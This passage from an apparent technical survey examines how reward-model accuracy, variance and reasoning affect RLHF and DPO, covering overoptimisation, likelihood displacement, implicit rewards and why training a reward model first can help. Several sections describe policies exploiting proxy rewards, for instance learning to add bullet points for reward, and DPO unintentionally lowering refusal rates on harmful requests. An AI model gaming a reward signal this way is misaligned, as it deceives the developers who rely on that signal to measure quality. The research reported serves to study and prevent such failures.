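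In the first couple of epochs, roughly one pass over the prompts, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The flattened version, although perfectly accurate, raised it much more slowly than the less accurate proxies. When training went on long enough, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Training on the accurate rewards also reached any given level of true reward with less drift from the reference policy. A wide but inaccurate proxy is therefore useful mainly in short runs. Developers often keep RLHF runs short because longer ones are more prone to reward hacking.

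Reward variance predicted the gain in true reward well in one experiment but much less well in three others. In the first, the correlation after one epoch was 0.83 across the six reward models. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's responses was −0.28, negative partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model deliberately given low variance. In the three further experiments, which used a policy of 1 billion parameters, the correlation for variance was between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance predicted the gain in proxy reward much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward better than variance alone in all four experiments, though only slightly in one.

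A test with four public reward models shows why both variance and accuracy matter. Of the four, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for every policy. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with it raised the reward model's score by 0.90 standard deviations and the true reward by 0.27. With RM-Tulu-V2-8B, the reward model's score rose less (0.74) but the true reward rose more (0.32).

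The same test only partly supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy. For three policies of about 1 billion parameters, a different reward model came first each time, in one case by 0.176 to 0.173. For three policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first every time. It also had the highest score of the four reward models on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, so choosing by benchmark score would have picked the best reward model for these three policies.

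### Benchmark scores and trained policies

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark and checked it against both main uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One area uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the gap between the reward model's scores for right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers.

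The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. The team sampled 16 responses to each test prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The team had also tried sampling from stronger models, but so many of those models' responses were already correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

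The results were different for PPO. The team trained the same Tülu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1. The DPO version of Tülu 3, trained on the same preference data as the reward models, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three made bad on purpose with flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
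| Nine built on Tülu 3, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu 3, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified a very bad reward model, which harmed the policy. Among the nine good matching models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points with no visible effect on the policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

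The three reward models with the highest scores trained some of the worst policies. They came from a different lineage than the policies, although the two lineages, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3, share a pretrained model and differ only in post-training. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap with the better policies.

These three reward models also gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-n sampling, with responses from the same policy that they trained badly. They could evidently rank that policy's responses, at least on the test prompts. They may have trained it badly because their scores were too close together on the training prompts, as the theory of Razin and colleagues would suggest, or because they made errors on responses that the policy began to give only as it drifted. The benchmark and best-of-n results cannot show which explanation is correct.

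Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy model, rather than download the reward model itself. This advice is sensible, but the finding about lineage rests on three reward models built on a single other model. Training can also succeed when the lineages differ. The four public reward models in the earlier experiment were built on Gemma and Llama models, and all of them raised the true reward of Pythia policies.

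### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out a judgement before naming the better response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Each grader then supplied the reward for training the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's test results kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

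The graders gave different reasons for their verdicts. In one illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and gives advice in bullet points, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A grader picks the sympathetic response because bullet points are easier to scan. The verdict is right, but a policy trained on such verdicts can earn reward by adding bullet points to any response, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

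Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons miss the decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark built from human reviews, the rate was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B. They also measured how often a grader got both the verdict and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score correlated at 0.947 with the results of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone. The other two benchmarks gave similar figures.

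The comparison covers only a handful of graders, and one failed run strongly influences it. Across the six trained policies whose scores the paper lists, which exclude the collapsed one, the correlations on HelpSteer3 work out to about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for the verdict alone. So accuracy ranked the ordinary runs fairly well but did not predict the collapse. Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both prepared the reference reasons and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them, though on HelpSteer3 it worked from human annotators' reviews.

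Better evidence comes from changing the grader's reasons and measuring the effect on the policy. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further as a grader in two ways. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded correct verdicts only if the reasons were also sound, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with the first grader and to 61.7 with the second. The graders differed by less than one point in accuracy, but the resulting policies differed by 2.3 points. The gains came mostly from tests of conversation. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, the policy's score fell from 67.6 to 64.8 with the first grader and to 67.2 with the second.

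### What a plateau means

The nine matching reward models in the PPO experiment suggest that, past a modest level, a better reward model no longer improves the policy. An older experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the same impression. Enlarging the reward model for a 13-billion-parameter policy from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the gain from choosing among 16 responses from 5.8 to 10.3 points. When the policy was trained with PPO, the larger reward model raised its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised its average over all evaluations only from 62.2 to 62.8.

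Such averages understate improvements in the reward when they include categories that barely change. In that study, Ivison and colleagues also trained policies on 14 different preference datasets, and factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point whichever dataset they used. Averages can also hide gains in one category that are offset by losses in others. Replacing the original 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on a wider mix of data raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 26.1% to 31.6%, but the overall average fell from 62.2 to 61.8.

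The training prompts also matter. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from 46% to 58% with general prompts, and to 62% with prompts from the GSM8K training set. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with mathematical prompts than with general prompts like those in its training data. A large reward model can therefore have abilities that improve the policy only when the training prompts require them.

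The measured effect of reward model size can depend on the evaluation. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, largely by making responses longer. After scores were corrected for length and other style features, the largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best policy. That policy also scored about 3 points higher on the math benchmark AIME25 than the one trained with the smallest reward model, while results on code differed by less than 1 point.

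*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that an evaluation can miss real differences between reward models. The study trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same starting policy as in the PPO runs above, with 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on knowledge of different cultures. The reward models' scores on a general benchmark, translated into many languages, explained less than 10% of the variation between the policies. Their scores on a new benchmark about ten specific cultures explained more than 60%. Reward quality clearly mattered in these runs, but only a benchmark that measured cultural knowledge could detect it. The true relationship may be somewhat weaker than the 60% figure suggests, because GPT-4o helped to build the new benchmark and also graded the policies on two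 of the three tests.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report a similar result for personal preferences. Each pair in their benchmark contains two responses of good general quality, but only one meets the particular user's needs. Reward models' scores on this benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO better than their scores on earlier benchmarks did. This is partly by design, because the team used the same kind of personal criteria to build the benchmark and to grade the policies. The best reward model they tested got at most 76% of the pairs right in any subject area, so reward models can still improve on qualities that general benchmarks do not cover.

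None of this proves that the nine matching reward models would have produced different results under a better test. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each, which leaves out any damage that a weaker reward model does later in a run. The preference data may also have determined how well the policies scored. Six of the nine reward models learned from the same preference data as the DPO model, and the other three from that data plus a second dataset. All nine policies finished within a point of the DPO model's 60.3. Ivison and colleagues likewise concluded that the quality of the preference data matters more than the reward model. They found that better data added up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness.

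## Does DPO escape the problem by doing without a reward model?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived DPO from the same KL-penalised objective that RLHF uses, by showing that a policy's own probabilities imply a reward. The policy therefore has no separate reward model to exploit, but later experiments found that quality still rises and then falls as training continues, much as it does in RLHF.

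### From the objective to the loss

For a prompt x and a reward r, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y, is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the objective is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

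Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in place of π*. For a pair with a chosen and a rejected response, the difference in implicit reward is

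m = β · log [π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β · log [π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)]

and the loss has the same form as in training a reward model:

loss = log(1 + e^−m)

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0, and that β is 0.5. The best policy gives the first response 88% of the time. The implicit rewards are then 0.28 and −0.72. Like the original rewards, they differ by 1, and the preferences depend only on this difference. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

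### What DPO removes and what it keeps

In RLHF, training makes a new response more likely when the reward model overrates it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset and never scores new responses, so the policy cannot find errors this way.

However, DPO's preference data are just as limited and noisy, and its implicit reward can also be wrong. A separate reward model can overrate a bad response without harm if the policy never gives that response. An error in DPO's implicit reward is already in the policy, because a response gets a high implicit reward only by becoming more likely than under the reference policy.

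The derivation also describes an ideal case in which the policy fits the preferences over all possible responses, whereas a real dataset often has just two responses per prompt. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimisation would appear under these conditions. One of their dialogue policies became slightly worse late in training, and they asked whether this was an example of overoptimisation.

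### How the chosen response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference m, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −10 under both the policy and the reference policy, and β is 0.1. Then m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen response falls to −12 and the rejected one to −16, m is 0.1 × (−2 + 6) = 0.4 and the loss drops to 0.513, although the chosen response is now about a seventh as likely as before. Any other changes that put the chosen response's log-probability 4 above the rejected one's would give the same loss.

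| Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Loss | Probability of chosen response compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −12 | 0.513 | 7.4 times as high |
| −10 | −14 | 0.513 | the same |
| −12 | −16 | 0.513 | about a seventh |
| −30 | −34 | 0.513 | about two billionths |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are as good as the preferred ones, for example because they say the same thing in other words, but it can be catastrophic if they mean the opposite.

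Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues found it even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the words that gained probability were variants such as lowercase "yes".

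The cause is how a language model represents words. It scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of an internal vector, computed from the text so far, and the candidate's own vector. A DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example where the first number stands for negation, the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−1, 2). Adding it to the internal vector leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 5 and raises "Yes" by 4. Because "Never" is more negative than "No", learning to prefer "No" pushes the model away from negation in general. Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the score of "No", so the net result varies between models.

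For longer responses, the theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response, the score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the groups with low scores they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign.

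Most worryingly, DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the training is meant only to teach refusal. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in a set of harmful requests, and treated refusals as preferred. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so the remedy requires discarding most of the data.

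Displacement probably does less harm in ordinary chat, where many responses are acceptable, than in mathematics, where most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. DPO has often improved models in chat, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which it tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a reason.

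### The same rise and fall as in RLHF

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of overoptimisation in DPO, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of β. They then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries of 256 other posts with the summaries in the dataset, and used the win rate as a proxy for the true reward.

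They also tested two relatives of DPO that apply different losses to the same difference in implicit reward, m. IPO uses (m − 1)², which penalises differences above 1 as well as below. SLiC uses the larger of 0 and 1 − m, so a pair adds nothing to the loss once m reaches 1.

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In runs with a low β, which allows more drift, the policy usually performed best after training on a quarter of the data, and further training made it worse. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two, and little or not at all with the largest model.

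Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b · log d), also fitted these win rates well. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data show that win rates rise and then fall but don't determine the exact curve. The same pattern appeared with a Gemma model trained on dialogue data.

A length penalty changed the trade-off between drift and quality, but the win rate still declined. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who watches only these training statistics could therefore keep training long after the policy has started to get worse.

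A later experiment on the same kind of data shows how large the decline can be. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used DPO with β at 0.01 to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

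Some likelihood displacement is a normal part of learning, so displacement alone does not explain the fall in quality. Developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses before they apply DPO, so the chosen responses resemble samples from it. For samples from the reference policy, the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy. In the 2024 experiments, win rates first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only when their likelihood fell further.

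### What hacking means when no score is queried

A DPO policy receives no score for what it writes, so Rafailov and colleagues consider the term "reward hacking" poorly defined for DPO. The equivalent is that the policy shifts probability to responses that no comparison in the dataset covers.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has compared the third with anything. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could therefore minimise the loss by giving each of them half the time, or by giving each 0.1% of the time and the third response 99.8% of the time, even if the third is gibberish.

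The contradictory labels give the loss in the example an exact minimum, whereas with a single consistent comparison it would keep falling as the difference grows. Even without contradictory labels, lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount does not change the loss for that pair, and the data do not determine where the lost probability goes.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They first trained it to imitate three paths, then on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither stage. The DPO results varied a lot between repetitions, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well. Some movement of this kind is desirable, because the best response to a prompt may not be in the dataset. But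 the loss provides no way to tell a better response from a worse one if neither is in the data.

### Why the built-in KL penalty does not prevent this

DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty on all responses, so one might expect the penalty to limit such shifts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why it does not. Near the start of training, when m is small, the DPO loss is approximately

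0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

For the pair in the earlier example, with m at 0.4, this gives 0.693 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.513. The term −m/2 favors a larger difference between the responses, and the squared term limits it. If the responses come from the current policy, the squared term has the same effect on average as the KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, it constrains the policy only on the responses in the data. As the policy drifts away from the reference policy, the squared term also starts to lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

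Pipano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They proved that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty counts only the responses in the dataset. If a response becomes t times as likely as it was under the reference policy, it adds π₀(y|x) · t · log t to the KL divergence. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. Over all responses, these terms add up to at least zero, because a fall in one probability requires a rise in another, but over just two responses their sum can be negative. Under the weaker objective, the best policy therefore gives every response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its original probability. The proof assumes that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, which is nearly always true. It describes only the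 best policy, not how the policy changes during training.

### Corrections since 2025

Pipano and colleagues replaced t · log t in the penalty with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting method, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a separate β for each response. If a chosen response becomes half as likely, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference policy. Under DPO, more than 99% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data lost more in each of the next three, compared with 4% under SquaredPO.

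In the summarisation experiment, SquaredPO's win rate against the original model was 50.8% after one pass, 50.6% after two and 51.0% after four. This is far better than DPO's 34.7%, but hardly better than the original model. The correction prevented the damage from long training, but the extra training didn't improve the model. DPO did at least as well when stopped after one pass. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with settings that are standard for DPO.

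Nguyen and colleagues instead multiply the loss for each pair by a weight equal to the product of the ratios π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for the chosen and the rejected response, up to a cap. In the earlier example, the weight would be e^−2 × e^−6, or about 0.0003, so the pair would have almost no influence on the policy. Training thus slows down once the policy no longer resembles the one that produced the data.

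They tested this method, IS-DPO, with Llama-3.2-3B on summaries, using a separate reward model as the true reward. With β at 0.01, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO levelled off at about 30 nats of drift and kept its quality. On a dialogue dataset, its responses won 74.0% of GPT-4 comparisons against the chosen responses in the data, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Its gains on two general chat benchmarks were small.

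A simpler correction adds an imitation term to the loss, which trains the policy to reproduce the chosen responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and reported little of the usual decline in the likelihood of those responses, but did not test whether the decline would have occurred without the term. Keeping their likelihood high does not guarantee a better policy. In the dialogue experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with an imitation term won 66.5% of comparisons, less than plain DPO.

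Such corrections also may not improve DPO when it is run well. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants outperformed the original once the results were adjusted for the number of tests. The corrections above made the most difference when β was low and training was long, and a careful developer can avoid both conditions.

### How implicit rewards handle new responses

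The implicit reward can rank responses like any other reward model. If it misranks responses outside its training data, the policy has learned something that does not generalize to those responses.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit rewards with separate reward models trained on the same preference data, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, the two were about equally good, with the separate model doing better in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the separate model did better in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The gap also appeared when only the source of the prompts changed, or only the model that wrote the responses.

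*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the cause. The two kinds of reward can use the same network, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. A separate reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which largely reflects the meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, so it depends on the exact wording.

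In a controlled test, both kinds of reward were trained to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. This can happen because words that could fill the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word can make "Sure" less likely, and making "No" less likely can make "Never" more likely. The reward for a paraphrase can therefore move in the opposite direction from the reward for the original.

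They then trained rewards from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat data or on mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
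| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit rewards did worse whenever the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. After training on mathematics, they were hardly better than guessing on mathematical problems from another benchmark. When the subject changed, they did as well or better. After training on chat, they led by 10 points on mathematics and code, a real advantage that Razin and colleagues do not explain. The near-tie in the last row means little, since both kinds of reward scored close to chance. Razin and colleagues also used a test on cycles in graphs to rule out the idea that implicit rewards do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise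 them.

The two studies disagree about new examples from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found no gap, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points on chat data. Razin and colleagues attribute their gap to wording, because new examples from the same dataset resemble the old ones in content but use different words. This does not explain why Lin and colleagues found no gap. The studies used different models and settings, and Lin and colleagues trained the implicit rewards for twice as many passes over the data as the separate reward models.

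Lin and colleagues also tested whether the weaker generalisation affects the policy. They used an iterative form of DPO, in which the policy answers new prompts, a reward model labels the preferred answers, and the policy is trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. They started with a Gemma-2B policy already trained with DPO, which had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two rounds with labels from the policy's own implicit reward raised the win rate to 11.1%. Using labels from a separate reward model instead, trained on the same original preference data, raised it to 13.9% after two rounds.

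## Why can training a reward model first beat direct preference training?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain why it is puzzling that a separate reward model helps, as it did for Lin and colleagues. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from their comparisons of responses, so it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do, and it may contain less. Using it to score new responses from the policy adds no human judgements. RLHF should therefore do no better than training the policy directly on the comparisons, yet academic, industrial and open-source studies had repeatedly found that it did.

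### Why the two routes should give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy. The main assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that are implicit in the policies the policy network can represent. They also assume that each stage of training finds the exact optimum. The result holds regardless of the number of comparisons or the range of responses they cover.

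The proof has two steps. First, reward-model training and DPO minimise the same loss on the same comparisons. If they also optimise over the same set of reward functions, they arrive at the same one, so the learned reward is the implicit reward of the DPO policy. Second, the derivation of DPO shows that the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for an implicit reward is the policy that defines that reward. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward therefore returns the DPO policy.

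When Swamy and colleagues include a reference policy, they also assume that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the result for unlimited data that doesn't need this assumption.

The two classes are plausibly equivalent, because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer. If RLHF outperforms direct preference training even when they are equivalent, the cause is probably what is easy to learn in training rather than what the networks can represent.

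### One optimiser for both routes

PPO and DPO differ in many ways besides the reward model, so Swamy and colleagues used DPO as the optimiser both with and without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries.

The direct route applied DPO to the human comparisons. The other route first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same model with one added linear layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on pairs of the best and worst summaries. Both routes used the same learning rate and other DPO settings.

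GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries on 600 other posts, and training with the reward model did better than direct training for the same number of steps. Its lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when Swamy and colleagues varied the share of the human comparisons used in training. Training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already been through DPO, by more than a second pass of DPO over the human comparisons did. The improved policy scored higher on the training objective too, so a bias in GPT-4o's judgments cannot fully explain the gain.

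### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues object that the common explanation, that a policy learns more from its own responses, lacks a mechanism, because a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels those responses. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling any responses.

Another proposed explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy. But when researchers in earlier studies added an explicit KL penalty to DPO, the gap did not fully close. Swamy and colleagues also argue against this explanation, because both of their routes used the same loss with the same penalty. Their evidence is weaker, because the same loss can restrain the policy more in one route than in the other. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the DPO loss restrains the policy only on the responses in its training data, so it works better when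 those responses are the policy's own.

Swamy and colleagues tested two further explanations, both about the data, and their results count against both. The first is that extra samples might make the optimum easier to find even if they contain no new information, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier to solve. However, nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries barely changed the win rate. The second is that reward models might make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. The team therefore built a narrower dataset, with summaries from a single policy and labels from GPT-4o, and a reward model trained on it could still improve the DPO policy.

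The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues confirmed that they do, but found that separate reward models were also more accurate than implicit rewards on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. An implicit reward trained without a reference policy was second most accurate, and DPO's implicit reward was least accurate. The ranking was the same when the rewards were used to choose among many sampled summaries. Better generalisation therefore also needs to be explained.

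### Judging can be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from tasks where a good response is easier to recognise than to produce. They give the example of a maze, where it is easier to check that a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall than to learn a policy that picks the right direction at every square.

A policy that writes one token at a time has the same difficulty. Suppose that each response has an opening and an ending, that a good ending earns a reward of 2 and a bad one 0, and that β is 1. The reference policy chooses openings A and B equally often. It continues A with a good ending 90% of the time and B with a good ending 10% of the time. A reward model only has to recognise good endings, but the best policy also has to choose the opening. It weights each opening by the average of e^reward over the endings that follow:

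A: 0.9 × e² + 0.1 = 6.75

B: 0.1 × e² + 0.9 = 1.64

The best policy therefore opens with A about 80% of the time. This preference for A isn't in the reward. It depends on how the reference policy continues each opening. A policy that writes 50 tokens needs a value of this kind for every possible token at each of the 50 steps. In theory, the reward and the policy can each be computed from the other, but the policy is more complicated, and DPO has to learn it directly.

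Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that reward model training therefore settles on a fairly simple rule for judging. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches among all policies. Using a reward model adds the assumption that the reasons behind people's preferences are simple, though it adds no information about those preferences. If the assumption is right, fewer comparisons are enough.

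Two kinds of evidence suggest that judging responses is easier for models than writing them. In the summarisation task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Larger reward models did help in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, so this result may be specific to short summaries. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports best-of-n results on tasks that no program can check. The selected responses won more than half of their comparisons from n = 2 onwards. Their win rate rose steadily with n and was higher for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

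### How large is the statistical advantage?

Shi and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem for a small task. The policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d numerical features. With n comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of order

k · log(d) / n

while DPO's error is at least of order

d / n

once n is large. DPO cannot exploit the small number of relevant features, because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference policy writes next. Nearly all the features then matter.

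The theorem is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for a large effect. Shi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which between 4.2% and 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features and a share of 5%, the error expressions come to about 1,700/n for the reward model and 4,100/n for DPO, a factor of 2.4 before any constants. To get the smaller error, reward-model training also has to search explicitly for a solution with few features, which ordinary training does not do. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order √(k · log(d)/n), which is no smaller than d/n at the sample sizes for which they proved DPO's lower limit.

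They also trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward when there were few comparisons.

Shi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the best policy. DPO may still do worse in this case even when trained on fresh comparisons labelled according to the true reward. If instead the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

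In small experiments by Shi and colleagues, RLHF did better than DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last layers of the reward model were trained. They suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper. So training a reward model first helps only if the reward model is good enough.

### Removing the difference between judging and generating

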